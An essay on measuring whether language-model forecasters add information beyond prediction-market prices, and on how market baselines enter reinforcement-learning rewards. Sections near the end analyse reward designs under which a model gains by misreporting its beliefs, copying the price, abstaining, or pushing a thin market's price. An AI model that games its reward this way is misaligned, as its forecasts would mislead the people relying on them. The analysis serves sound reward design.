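Suppose the price is 60% and a model forecasts 30% without seeing it. If the model forecasts 60% after seeing the price, the weight is 1 and it has copied the price. If it forecasts 45%, the weight is 0.5. A model that forecasts 59% without the price and 60% with it reached nearly the same answer independently, although its final forecast is identical to the copied one. The formula is unreliable here because it divides by the difference between the price and the first forecast, which is only one point, and a model's forecasts often vary by more than that from run to run. Researchers should therefore average several runs and estimate the weight from questions where the price is far from the forecast made without it.

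Alur and colleagues ran all four combinations of price and search on 76 ForecastBench market questions. The price alone scored 0.097.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

*Brier scores; lower is better.*

Without search, the model improved when it saw the price but still did worse than the price alone, as did ForecastBench's own models. With search, the model beat a price it hadn't been shown, which copying can't explain if the block on market websites worked. But that result could be luck, because an edge of 0.012 on 76 questions is only about 1.5 standard errors if it varies as much as the superforecasters' edge did.

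Tao and colleagues compared the forecasts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made without seeing the market price to those it made while trading, when it could see the price. Once it saw the price, Gemini kept about half of its disagreement with the market. It rarely copied the price outright, and when it had clearly disagreed, it almost always stayed on the same side of the price. This suggests that an AI anchored to market trackers might partly resist the market's overreactions, although Good Judgment claims it can't. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini also had to decide what to buy and sell when it saw the price.

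Gemini's deficit to the market fell from 0.028 to 0.010 when it had the price. If its disagreements with the market contained no useful information, moving every forecast halfway to the price would have cut the deficit to a quarter of its original size, or 0.007, so the improvement doesn't mean that Gemini used the price cleverly.

### When the price is wrong or out of date

A model that copies the market price also copies its errors, so questions on which the price was wrong should help to show whether a model is copying. One ForecastGym question was whether a new release would get a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after release, and the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50%. The answer was Yes, and the models could not have copied those forecasts from the market.

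Independent mistakes are just as informative. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, the market's probability of a rise went up while all four models' forecasts drifted down. The models had kept notes that emphasized falling inflation, and they kept forecasting on that basis. Their forecasts were wrong but clearly weren't following the price.

Researchers can't test for copying by using only the questions on which the market did badly. One in ten events priced at 10 cents should happen, and the price isn't necessarily wrong when one does. A model that always exaggerates the chance of unlikely events would look independent and perceptive if it were judged only on those questions.

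Questions whose price changed after the model was shown it, but before the forecast was due, are better for detecting copying. Suppose the model is shown a price of 30%, an announcement follows, and the price is 60% when the forecast is due. A model that forecasts 30% has probably copied the price it was shown. A forecast of 60% is ambiguous, because the model may have read the announcement or looked up the new price. Running the model again with market prices removed from its search results would distinguish between these explanations.

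The most direct test is to show the model a false price. Researchers could give every copy of a model the same news, but randomly tell some copies that the market is at 40% and others that it is at 60%. If the two groups' average forecasts differ by 20 points, the model is copying the price, while a difference of 5 points means it gives the price a weight of about a quarter. This test works even when the model's own estimate equals the real price, which is when correlation and exact matches are least useful for distinguishing copying from independent agreement.

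## Does a model that matches the market add information to it?

A model can reproduce the market's probabilities without seeing any prices and still add nothing for someone who already has the prices. Conversely, a model that scores slightly worse than the market may contain information the traders lack. Comparing the two scores can't distinguish these cases, so the test is whether combining the model's forecast with the market's improves on the market's alone.

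### What averaging gains

Suppose the price and the model each miss the true chance by a random error with variance *v*, and the two errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has a variance of

*v*(1 + *r*)/2

If *v* is 0.01, each forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points. Averaging the two forecasts halves the variance to 0.005 if their errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 0.01 if the errors are identical (*r* = 1). The model's expected Brier edge is zero in both cases.

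Nobody can observe the true chance, but a researcher can still calculate the gain from settled questions. With price *b*, forecast *p* and outcome *x*,

[(*b* + *p*)/2 − *x*]² = ½(*b* − *x*)² + ½(*p* − *x*)² − ¼(*p* − *b*)²

If the model and the market price have the same Brier score, the average of their forecasts scores better than either by a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. Averaging the price with a model that typically differs from it by 10 percentage points would have improved the price's score by 0.0025. If the model stayed within half a point of the price, the improvement would have been less than 0.00001. The formula is exact for the questions already scored, but a tie can be luck, so the gain on new questions may differ.

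A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve the forecast when combined with the price. Suppose the price's errors have a variance of 0.01, the model's have a variance of 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. The best combination puts two-thirds of the weight on the price and one-third on the model, which reduces the variance to 0.0067. If the errors are correlated, the model should get a positive weight only when the correlation is below the ratio of the price's typical error to the model's, which is 0.71 here. A low correlation isn't enough by itself, though. Of the ten models in TimeSeek, Intellect-3 had the errors least correlated with the market's, but Lee and colleagues note that it also forecast toss-ups poorly.

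### How to test for information beyond the price

The most direct test is to find the best weight *w* in the combined forecast *b* + *w*(*p* − *b*). Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive it for the Brier score:

*w* = average of (*p* − *b*)(*x* − *b*) / average of (*p* − *b*)²

Blending the model with the price improves the Brier score by the numerator squared, divided by the denominator. Suppose a model always differs from the price by 10 percentage points, and the true chance is on average 3 points from the price in the model's direction. The numerator is 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003 and the denominator is 0.10² = 0.01, so the model's weight in the blend is 0.3, and the blend's Brier score is 0.0009 better than the price's. The model's score alone would be 0.004 worse than the price's.

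Economists often use an encompassing regression instead. It is a logistic regression of the outcomes on both forecasts:

logit(chance) = *a* + *c*₁ logit(price) + *c*₂ logit(forecast)

If *c*₂ is zero, the price already contains everything useful in the forecast, or in economists' terms, the price encompasses the forecast. But *c*₂ is hard to estimate when the forecast resembles the price, because the data can't separate the contributions of two nearly identical inputs. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* split ForecastBench's questions into random halves and ranked the models by *c*₂ on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

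The gain in log-likelihood avoids the problem of dividing up the credit:

1. Fit the regression with only the price. This is the recalibration line for prices, so a model gets no credit for correcting a bias that such a line could correct.
2. Fit it again with the model's forecast added.
3. Subtract the average log score of the first fit from that of the second.
4. Subtract 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of questions.

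The last step is necessary because adding an input never worsens a regression's fit to the data it was fitted on, even if the input is random numbers. For a forecast that adds no information, 2*N* times the gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The false gain therefore averages about 1/(2*N*), or 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50. Researchers with enough questions can instead fit both regressions on half of the questions and score them on the other half.

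### Two years of ForecastBench models

Vaticinus Research applied this method in a June 2026 preprint. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it has an interest in how people measure them. The data cover 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, in which models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series made 370,972 forecasts on settled market questions.

The average gain was 0.0046 nats before the correction and 0.0012 after it. The corrected gain means that adding a model to the price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Fitting the regressions on half of one round's questions and scoring them on the other half also gave a gain close to zero.

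The preprint also compares 46 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including the price improved the models' Brier scores, as in Dominus's comparison, but the uncorrected information gain was close to zero both without the price (0.0008 nats) and with it (0.0028 nats).

The corrected gain shows no sign of rising with newer models. It fell by 0.004 nats a year and averaged −0.0024 nats for models released in 2026, but this isn't good evidence that models are getting worse. The true gain can't be negative, because the regression could give a useless forecast zero weight. Recent rounds also had only about 40 to 100 settled questions, so the correction alone was between 0.005 and 0.0125 nats, several times the effect being measured.

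Superforecasters did much better on the one round for which ForecastBench has released their forecasts. The 23 who answered at least 20 market questions added an average of 0.091 nats after the correction, about 75 times the models' average. On the 56 questions the superforecasters answered, they led the models by 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. They probably added information to the price, but the ratio of 75 is very uncertain. Each of them answered only about 28 of the questions, too few to repeat the split-half check. Some of their gain may also come from correcting biases in the price that a straight recalibration line misses.

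Outside teams' systems scored 0.0040 nats, slightly higher than ForecastBench's own runs. Teams entering the benchmark include xAI, Cassi and Mantic, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Many of these systems do research and use tools, so Vaticinus suggests that new information comes from research rather than from larger models. It offers this only as a hypothesis, because the average falls to roughly zero without the best round.

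### A system that did add something

The main evidence on the other side comes from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. Alur and colleagues estimated how much weight to give its forecasts when combining them with the market price, requiring both weights to be positive and sum to 1.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Price | Combined | Weight on AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
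| 1,610 from busier markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 64 on live markets | 0.100 | 0.111 | not reported | not reported |

*Brier scores; lower is better.*

On the ForecastBench questions, combining the system's forecasts with the market price did slightly worse than using the system's forecasts alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no signal. But the system already had the price when it made those forecasts, and its forecasts were worse without the price. So the price probably did add information, and the regression gave it little weight because the forecasts already included that information.

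The result on busier markets is more interesting because the system scored worse than the price (0.126 against 0.111), yet combining the two improved on the price alone. A reader who saw only those two scores would have discarded the system's forecasts. For the combination to score as well as it did, the system must typically have differed from the price by about 21 points.

The evidence is weaker than 1,610 questions would suggest, because the researchers took five questions from each of 322 markets. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, apparently calculated as if every question were independent. If the five questions from each market were complete duplicates, the interval would be 2.2 times as wide and would include zero. The correct width is probably between these two.

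The system couldn't have seen leaked outcomes for the 64 live markets, and it didn't see the market price. If its forecasts differed from the prices on those markets as much as they did on markets that were still open, a simple average of forecast and price would have scored about 0.093. That would be a useful improvement on 0.111, though 64 markets are too few to rely on.

### How much of the disagreement the designs explain

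An improvement of 0.005 in Brier score, like the one on busier markets, corresponds to at least 0.01 nats, about eight times the average in the Vaticinus preprint. Search probably explains much of the difference, because the AIA Forecaster had access to current news and most of ForecastBench's own runs did not.

Another difference is that the AIA Forecaster averages ten runs, while the ForecastBench figures come from individual configurations. In a test on a larger set of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. Random variation between runs obscures some of the information in a model's forecasts, so a single run will tend to show a smaller information gain.

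Some of the gain on busier markets could also come from leaked outcomes. The AIA Forecaster searched for news about events that had already happened, and its developers checked the effect of leaks on ForecastBench but not on this set. When Tao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 settled questions, it scored 0.224 using search results saved while the questions were open and 0.080 (lower is better) using results that the search service Exa returned after settlement, even with a date filter. Combining the second set of forecasts with a market price would have made Gemini appear to add a lot of information to the price.

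### Newer tests

Search can't be the whole explanation, because Tiwari and colleagues found a gain from models that never searched. They tested four fairly small open models on 4,974 questions for which a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical method had already given a probability. They gave each model only the question, its date and its settlement rules. For each question, they set the weights using only questions that had already settled.

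The best model alone scored 0.0946, much worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's 0.0757. Yet the combination scored 0.0732, an improvement of 0.0025 with a 95% interval from 0.0014 to 0.0037. Part of this improvement may come from information in the models about how often events of a particular kind happen, which is useful if the outside forecast left it out.

The gain depended heavily on the source. It was about 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on the forecasting site INFER, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants or the least trading, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. These results are consistent with Vaticinus's for busy markets. They also suggest that an average over all of ForecastBench's sources could hide a larger gain on sources with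 fewer participants or less trading.

The models made these forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't completely rule out leakage. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the interval (−0.0004 to +0.0049) included zero.

They also found that showing a model the outside forecast reduced the value of combining the two forecasts from 0.0015 to 0.0007. Anyone who plans to combine a model's forecast with a market price should therefore hide the price from the model, even though seeing it would improve the model's own score.

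Tao and colleagues tested current models with search and almost no leakage. Averaging the models' forecasts did no better than the best single model, and even a blend weighted towards the market scored slightly worse than the market alone. With 144 scored questions, the test could have missed a gain of a few thousandths.

In their analysis, the average of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market and gave high or low probabilities just as readily, but had only about half the market's resolution. An AI judge given the outcomes examined the worst losses to the market and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models missed as to information they misread.

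One question was about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The traders may have been following streaming counts or sales trackers that the search services didn't index. Misreading evidence was rarer than missing it, but could lead to errors just as large. Another question was whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week, when its own limits allowed at most 226. All four models had read about the limits, yet three gave a probability between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

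The choice of search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when they used the same service. This supports the idea that a model adds information to the market price mainly by finding things the traders haven't.

The result may also depend on the kind of contract. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied mention markets, in which people bet on whether someone will use a particular word, and found that combining a model's forecast with the market price did improve predictions. Language models have an obvious advantage at guessing what people will say, so the improvement may not carry over to markets on elections or wars.

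### What a match is worth

A model that ties with a busy market without seeing any prices has matched the combined judgment of many people with money at stake. This is strong evidence that the model is accurate, and its accuracy is most valuable on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a model that only matches the market could still be very useful.

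But the model has to match the market on questions similar to the ones it will be used for. In the test by Tao and colleagues, the models were almost level with the market on standard sports bets, and nearly all of their deficit came from other subjects. The sports result would therefore be a poor guide for choosing a model to forecast album sales. Questions without a market may also get less news coverage, which leaves the model less information to find.

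A match that comes from copying is worth very little, because anyone can look up the price.

### When other models help set the price

The market is becoming less independent of the models it is used to judge. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch bets on Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price, and its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Mantic, which sells AI forecasting systems, says that customers already use its forecasts to trade and that this is "probably already having a small impact". A founder of Preseen, a rival that also sells such systems, expects AI to dominate these markets soon.

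Nobody has measured how much of the trading comes from language models. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by Bitquery, which sells data on these markets, counted accounts that placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day, typically less than a minute apart. These accounts were 0.5% of the total but made 63% of trades between September 2025 and August 2026. In markets with more than a week to run, they accounted for only 16% of the money. Many of these accounts may be run by simple programs that react to other prices, and the count would miss a language model that trades once a day.

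AI traders could change the baseline. Suppose, for example, that people's average forecast and the models' shared forecast have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 0.01, and that the price is a weighted average of the two forecasts.

| Models' weight in the price | Price's error variance | Model's Brier edge | Gain from adding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01000 | 0 | 0.00500 |
| 25% | 0.00625 | −0.00375 | 0.00125 |
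| 50% | 0.00500 | −0.00500 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.01000 | 0 | 0 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. As its weight in the price rises to 50%, the price becomes more accurate than the model, and the model has less to add. At 100%, the two tie again because the price is the model's own forecast. The lack of an upward trend on ForecastBench could therefore partly reflect traders' use of better models, although this is unlikely to explain the low gains in 2024.

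Having many AI traders doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. If *N* forecasters each have error variance *v*, and any two have errors with correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is *v*[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make such similar predictions that averaging them gains little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated markets with ten AI agents, mainly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The agents were wrong about 44% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all ten would have been right or all ten wrong on about 0.3% of questions, but this happened far more often.

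AI traders could also remove some human errors from the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value, while human traders in the same setting consistently produced bubbles.

Researchers can check whether a new model's information overlaps with that of other models by adding the average forecast of several widely available models to the regression alongside the price. If the new model improves the fit only when that average is left out, its forecasts contain information that the price lacks, but anyone could have got it from the other models.

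## Does the market baseline change what a model learns in training?

A developer who wants a model to beat the market could train it on its edge instead of its plain Brier score. With the usual training methods, this makes little or no difference, because the market's score on a question is the same whatever the model answers.

Developers train forecasters with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The model reads a question, reasons about it and gives a probability. A program then scores the probability against the outcome, and that score is the reward. Most developers use past questions that settled after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes are available for scoring but don't appear in that data.

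### Subtracting the market's score

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for it. The policy gradient is the change in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest:

gradient = E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*)]

Here ∇ log π(*y*) is the direction that makes *y* more likely. The plain reward is the negative Brier score, −(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* the outcome. Training on the edge adds the price's own Brier score, *c* = (*b* − *x*)², to every reward. The added term contributes

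E[*c* ∇ log π(*y*)] = *c* Σ ∇π(*y*) = *c* ∇ Σ π(*y*) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition for this. The added term may be random, as an outcome is, but it must be independent of the answer once the prompt is fixed.

The market's score can still change the variance of the updates. Suppose a model outputs 0.70 half the time and 0.50 the other half, a single parameter (the log-odds of outputting 0.70) controls the choice, and the event happens.

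| Answer tried | Update, plain Brier | Update, edge over a price of 0.60 | Update, edge over a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.045 | +0.035 | +0.406 |
| 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.045 | −0.326 |
| Average | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.040 |

*A positive update makes the model more likely to say 0.70.*

The average update is the same in every column. The price of 0.60 makes the updates much steadier, but the price of 0.05 makes them far noisier. Almost any answer scores above 0.05, so the model learns to repeat whatever it tried.

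*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied simple choice problems in which subtracting either of two terms from the reward gave equal variance but different learning paths. With the lower term, the learner sometimes settled permanently on a second-best option. So an unchanged average gradient doesn't guarantee the same final model.

### Comparing several answers to one question

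Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method for most of the forecasters below, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The market's score is the same in every reward and therefore also in the average, so it cancels completely in each update, not just on average over many updates.

Suppose the price is 0.60, the event happens, and the model's three attempts answer 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. The plain rewards are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.04, and the edges are −0.09, +0.07 and +0.12. Subtracting each set's average turns both into −0.123, +0.037 and +0.087. Any other price would give the same three numbers.

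The group average includes the answer's own reward, which seems to break the independence condition. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the expected gradient by (*G* − 1)/*G* for *G* answers, or 7/8 for eight. They also warn that constant terms can stop averaging to zero when a system samples answers from a slightly different version of the model and clips the weights that correct for this. This doesn't affect the market's score in GRPO, because subtracting the group average cancels it before the weights are applied.

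The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts forecasts. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained a toy model on events with known probabilities. The model was well calibrated without the division, but with it, the model learned to give the highest available probability to events whose true probability was above 50% and the lowest to those below.

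Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can make a model overconfident because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose a model's answers cluster around a correct 80%. A small change in the answer alters the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the division reduces the weight of failures fourfold relative to successes. The model then learns as if the odds were 0.80 to 0.05, or about 94%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for questions with several outcomes. On real questions, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with the division, and 7.9% without it.

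### Rewards that do change the answer

Subtracting the market baseline from the reward is harmless because it changes the reward by the same amount whatever the model answers. Other ways of using the market in the reward change it by an amount that depends on the answer, which can make an honest forecast earn less on average than a dishonest one.

| Reward | Price | Model's belief | Best report |
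|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Edge if positive, otherwise zero | 60% | 65% | 0% |
| One minus the ratio to the price's Brier score | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Edge multiplied by distance from the price | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Negative Brier score, or zero for not answering | any | 90% | no answer |

If the reward counts only positive edges, mistakes carry no penalty, so the model maximizes its expected reward by always forecasting 0% or 100%. In the table's example, a forecast of 0% earns 0.36 if the event fails to happen, for an average of 0.126. A forecast of 100% averages 0.104, and the model's actual estimate of 65% averages only 0.024. Adding a small bonus for beating the market to the ordinary Brier reward distorts forecasts less, but it can still reward misreporting. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 for beating a price of 60%, and the model's estimate is 55%. Forecasting 61% instead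 lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.0036 but raises the chance of the bonus from 45% to 55%, which adds 0.01 to the expected reward.

The ratio has the same fault as the Brier skill score on a single question. A model that agrees with a price of *b* does best to report

*b*³ / [*b*³ + (1 − *b*)³]

which is 99.9% at a price of 90 cents. Dividing by the price's average score over the whole training set would avoid this, because one fixed number only rescales the rewards.

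If the reward is the edge multiplied by the distance between forecast and price, the model has an incentive to exaggerate its disagreement with the market. Its expected reward is highest when its forecast is a third further from the price than its actual belief is, up to the limits of 0% and 100%. If the distance multiplies the negative Brier score instead, the model can avoid every penalty by copying the price, which makes the weight zero. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy if the weight uses the gap between the price and some other forecast that the model can't influence.

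A proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, can also emphasise part of the probability range. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five proper scores, including one weighted towards low probabilities and one weighted towards probabilities near 50%. The resulting models differed. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the Brier score had a Brier score of 0.1648, while the one trained on the score weighted towards 50% had 0.1731 and clearly worse calibration. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck.

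Of the cases here, subtracting the market's score matters only when the model can choose which questions to answer. If the reward is the negative Brier score and silence earns zero, a model that is 90% sure expects −0.09 from answering, so it learns to say nothing. If the reward is instead the edge over the market, an honest answer has an expected reward of (*b* − *q*)², where *b* is the market price and *q* is the true chance, and this is never negative. But if the edge is averaged over answered questions, the model still gains by skipping those on which it nearly agrees with the price. Developers can also discourage silence by rewarding it less than an uninformed forecast. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues gave a reward of one minus the Brier score for a forecast and 0.55 for none, while a model with no idea could earn 0.75 by saying 50%.

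### A price in the prompt

Showing the model the price during training changes what it learns much more than subtracting the price's score does. A model that sees the price used as the baseline can copy it and get an edge of exactly zero on every question without doing any research. The model can also improve on the price, but the feedback is very noisy.

Suppose the market price is 60%, the true chance is 65%, and the model's own forecast is 30%. Moving from 30% to the price improves the model's expected Brier score by 0.12, and it takes about 23 independent questions like this one for that gain to equal two standard errors. Moving from the price to 65% improves the score by only 0.0025 and takes about 1,460 questions. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because all the answers are scored against the same outcome. A model can therefore learn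 to copy the price long before it learns when to disagree with it.

Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training for this reason. When they let models look it up in tests, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, against 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened the large commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, and the score of the smaller model they had trained by about 0.04. These differences were several times larger than any effect of training, so a comparison between two models could depend mostly on which one had access to the price.

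*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used the market price as the training target, on 512 of Polymarket's busiest questions. The argument is that a single outcome is a poor guide to a probability. If the true chance is 50% and the price is typically off by 10 points, the outcome's error variance is 25 times the price's. After training, a small model came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this reward is highest when the model reproduces the price, errors included, so it can't teach a model to beat the market.

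### When the model can move the price

The gradient argument assumes that the model can't affect the price it is scored against. This is true when training on past questions, because their prices are already fixed. The assumption could fail for a model that learns from live markets. What follows about that case is theoretical, and researchers haven't observed it in a trained forecaster.

A model that trades in a thin market could, like a participant in Foresight Arena, push the price away from its own forecast before the researcher records the price. The trades would lose money on average, but if the reward ignores those losses, the model learns to distort the baseline. It would gain nothing by trading under the plain Brier score, which doesn't depend on the market price.

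Traders who follow the model's forecasts create the opposite incentive. Suppose the price is 50%, the model correctly estimates 70%, and traders move the price halfway to whatever forecast it publishes. If the researcher records the price afterwards, publishing 70% gives an expected edge of 0.010, while publishing 63% gives 0.013, so the model is rewarded for understating its estimate. Recording the price before the model acts prevents both problems.

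Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, explicitly make the same assumption for agents that trade Tesla shares and Bitcoin. They subtract the asset's own return from the agent's and show that this doesn't change the best strategy, as long as the agent's trades don't move prices.

### How trained forecasters compare with the market

Published systems mostly use the plain Brier score as the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) does so on live questions and gives invalid answers the lowest possible reward. Mantic, in its post for the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score's penalties are bounded. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, added a reward for naming the right answer, because the Brier score alone discouraged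 their model from exploring hard questions. They also avoided yes-or-no market questions, where bad reasoning often earns a reward by luck.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another model grade each stage of the forecaster's research instead of using outcomes. The criteria included reliable sources and justified changes of probability. This grading gives quick feedback, but it doesn't guarantee that an honest probability earns the highest grade.

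| Paper | Reward | Polymarket questions | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Negative Brier score | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | One minus Brier score | 104 priced at 30–70 cents | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Chai and colleagues | Graded research | 126 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

*Brier scores; lower is better.*

All three trained models scored worse than the market price. They were tested on different sets of questions, so the gaps don't show which reward works best, and 126 questions are too few to be sure that Chai and colleagues' model is worse than the price. In a live test by Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the 2025 paper, its trained model also scored worse, with 0.199 on 251 questions against 0.170 for the price.

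A model can also beat other models without forecasting well. Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5 on all 265 of their questions taken together, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model.

Ye and colleagues trained their model on the negative Brier score and tested it on *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that hides market prices from the forecaster. Training reduced the model's deficit relative to the market from 0.73 to 0.40 nats. The trained model still assigned the actual outcome about a third less probability than the market did, on a geometric average.

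Most of that improvement came from using evidence better rather than finding more of it. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, was about 0.06 better than the original model's. The articles it chose improved the scores of two other companies' models by only about 0.01. In ForecastGym, models trailed the market mainly because they missed public information, so this kind of training may leave much of the gap.
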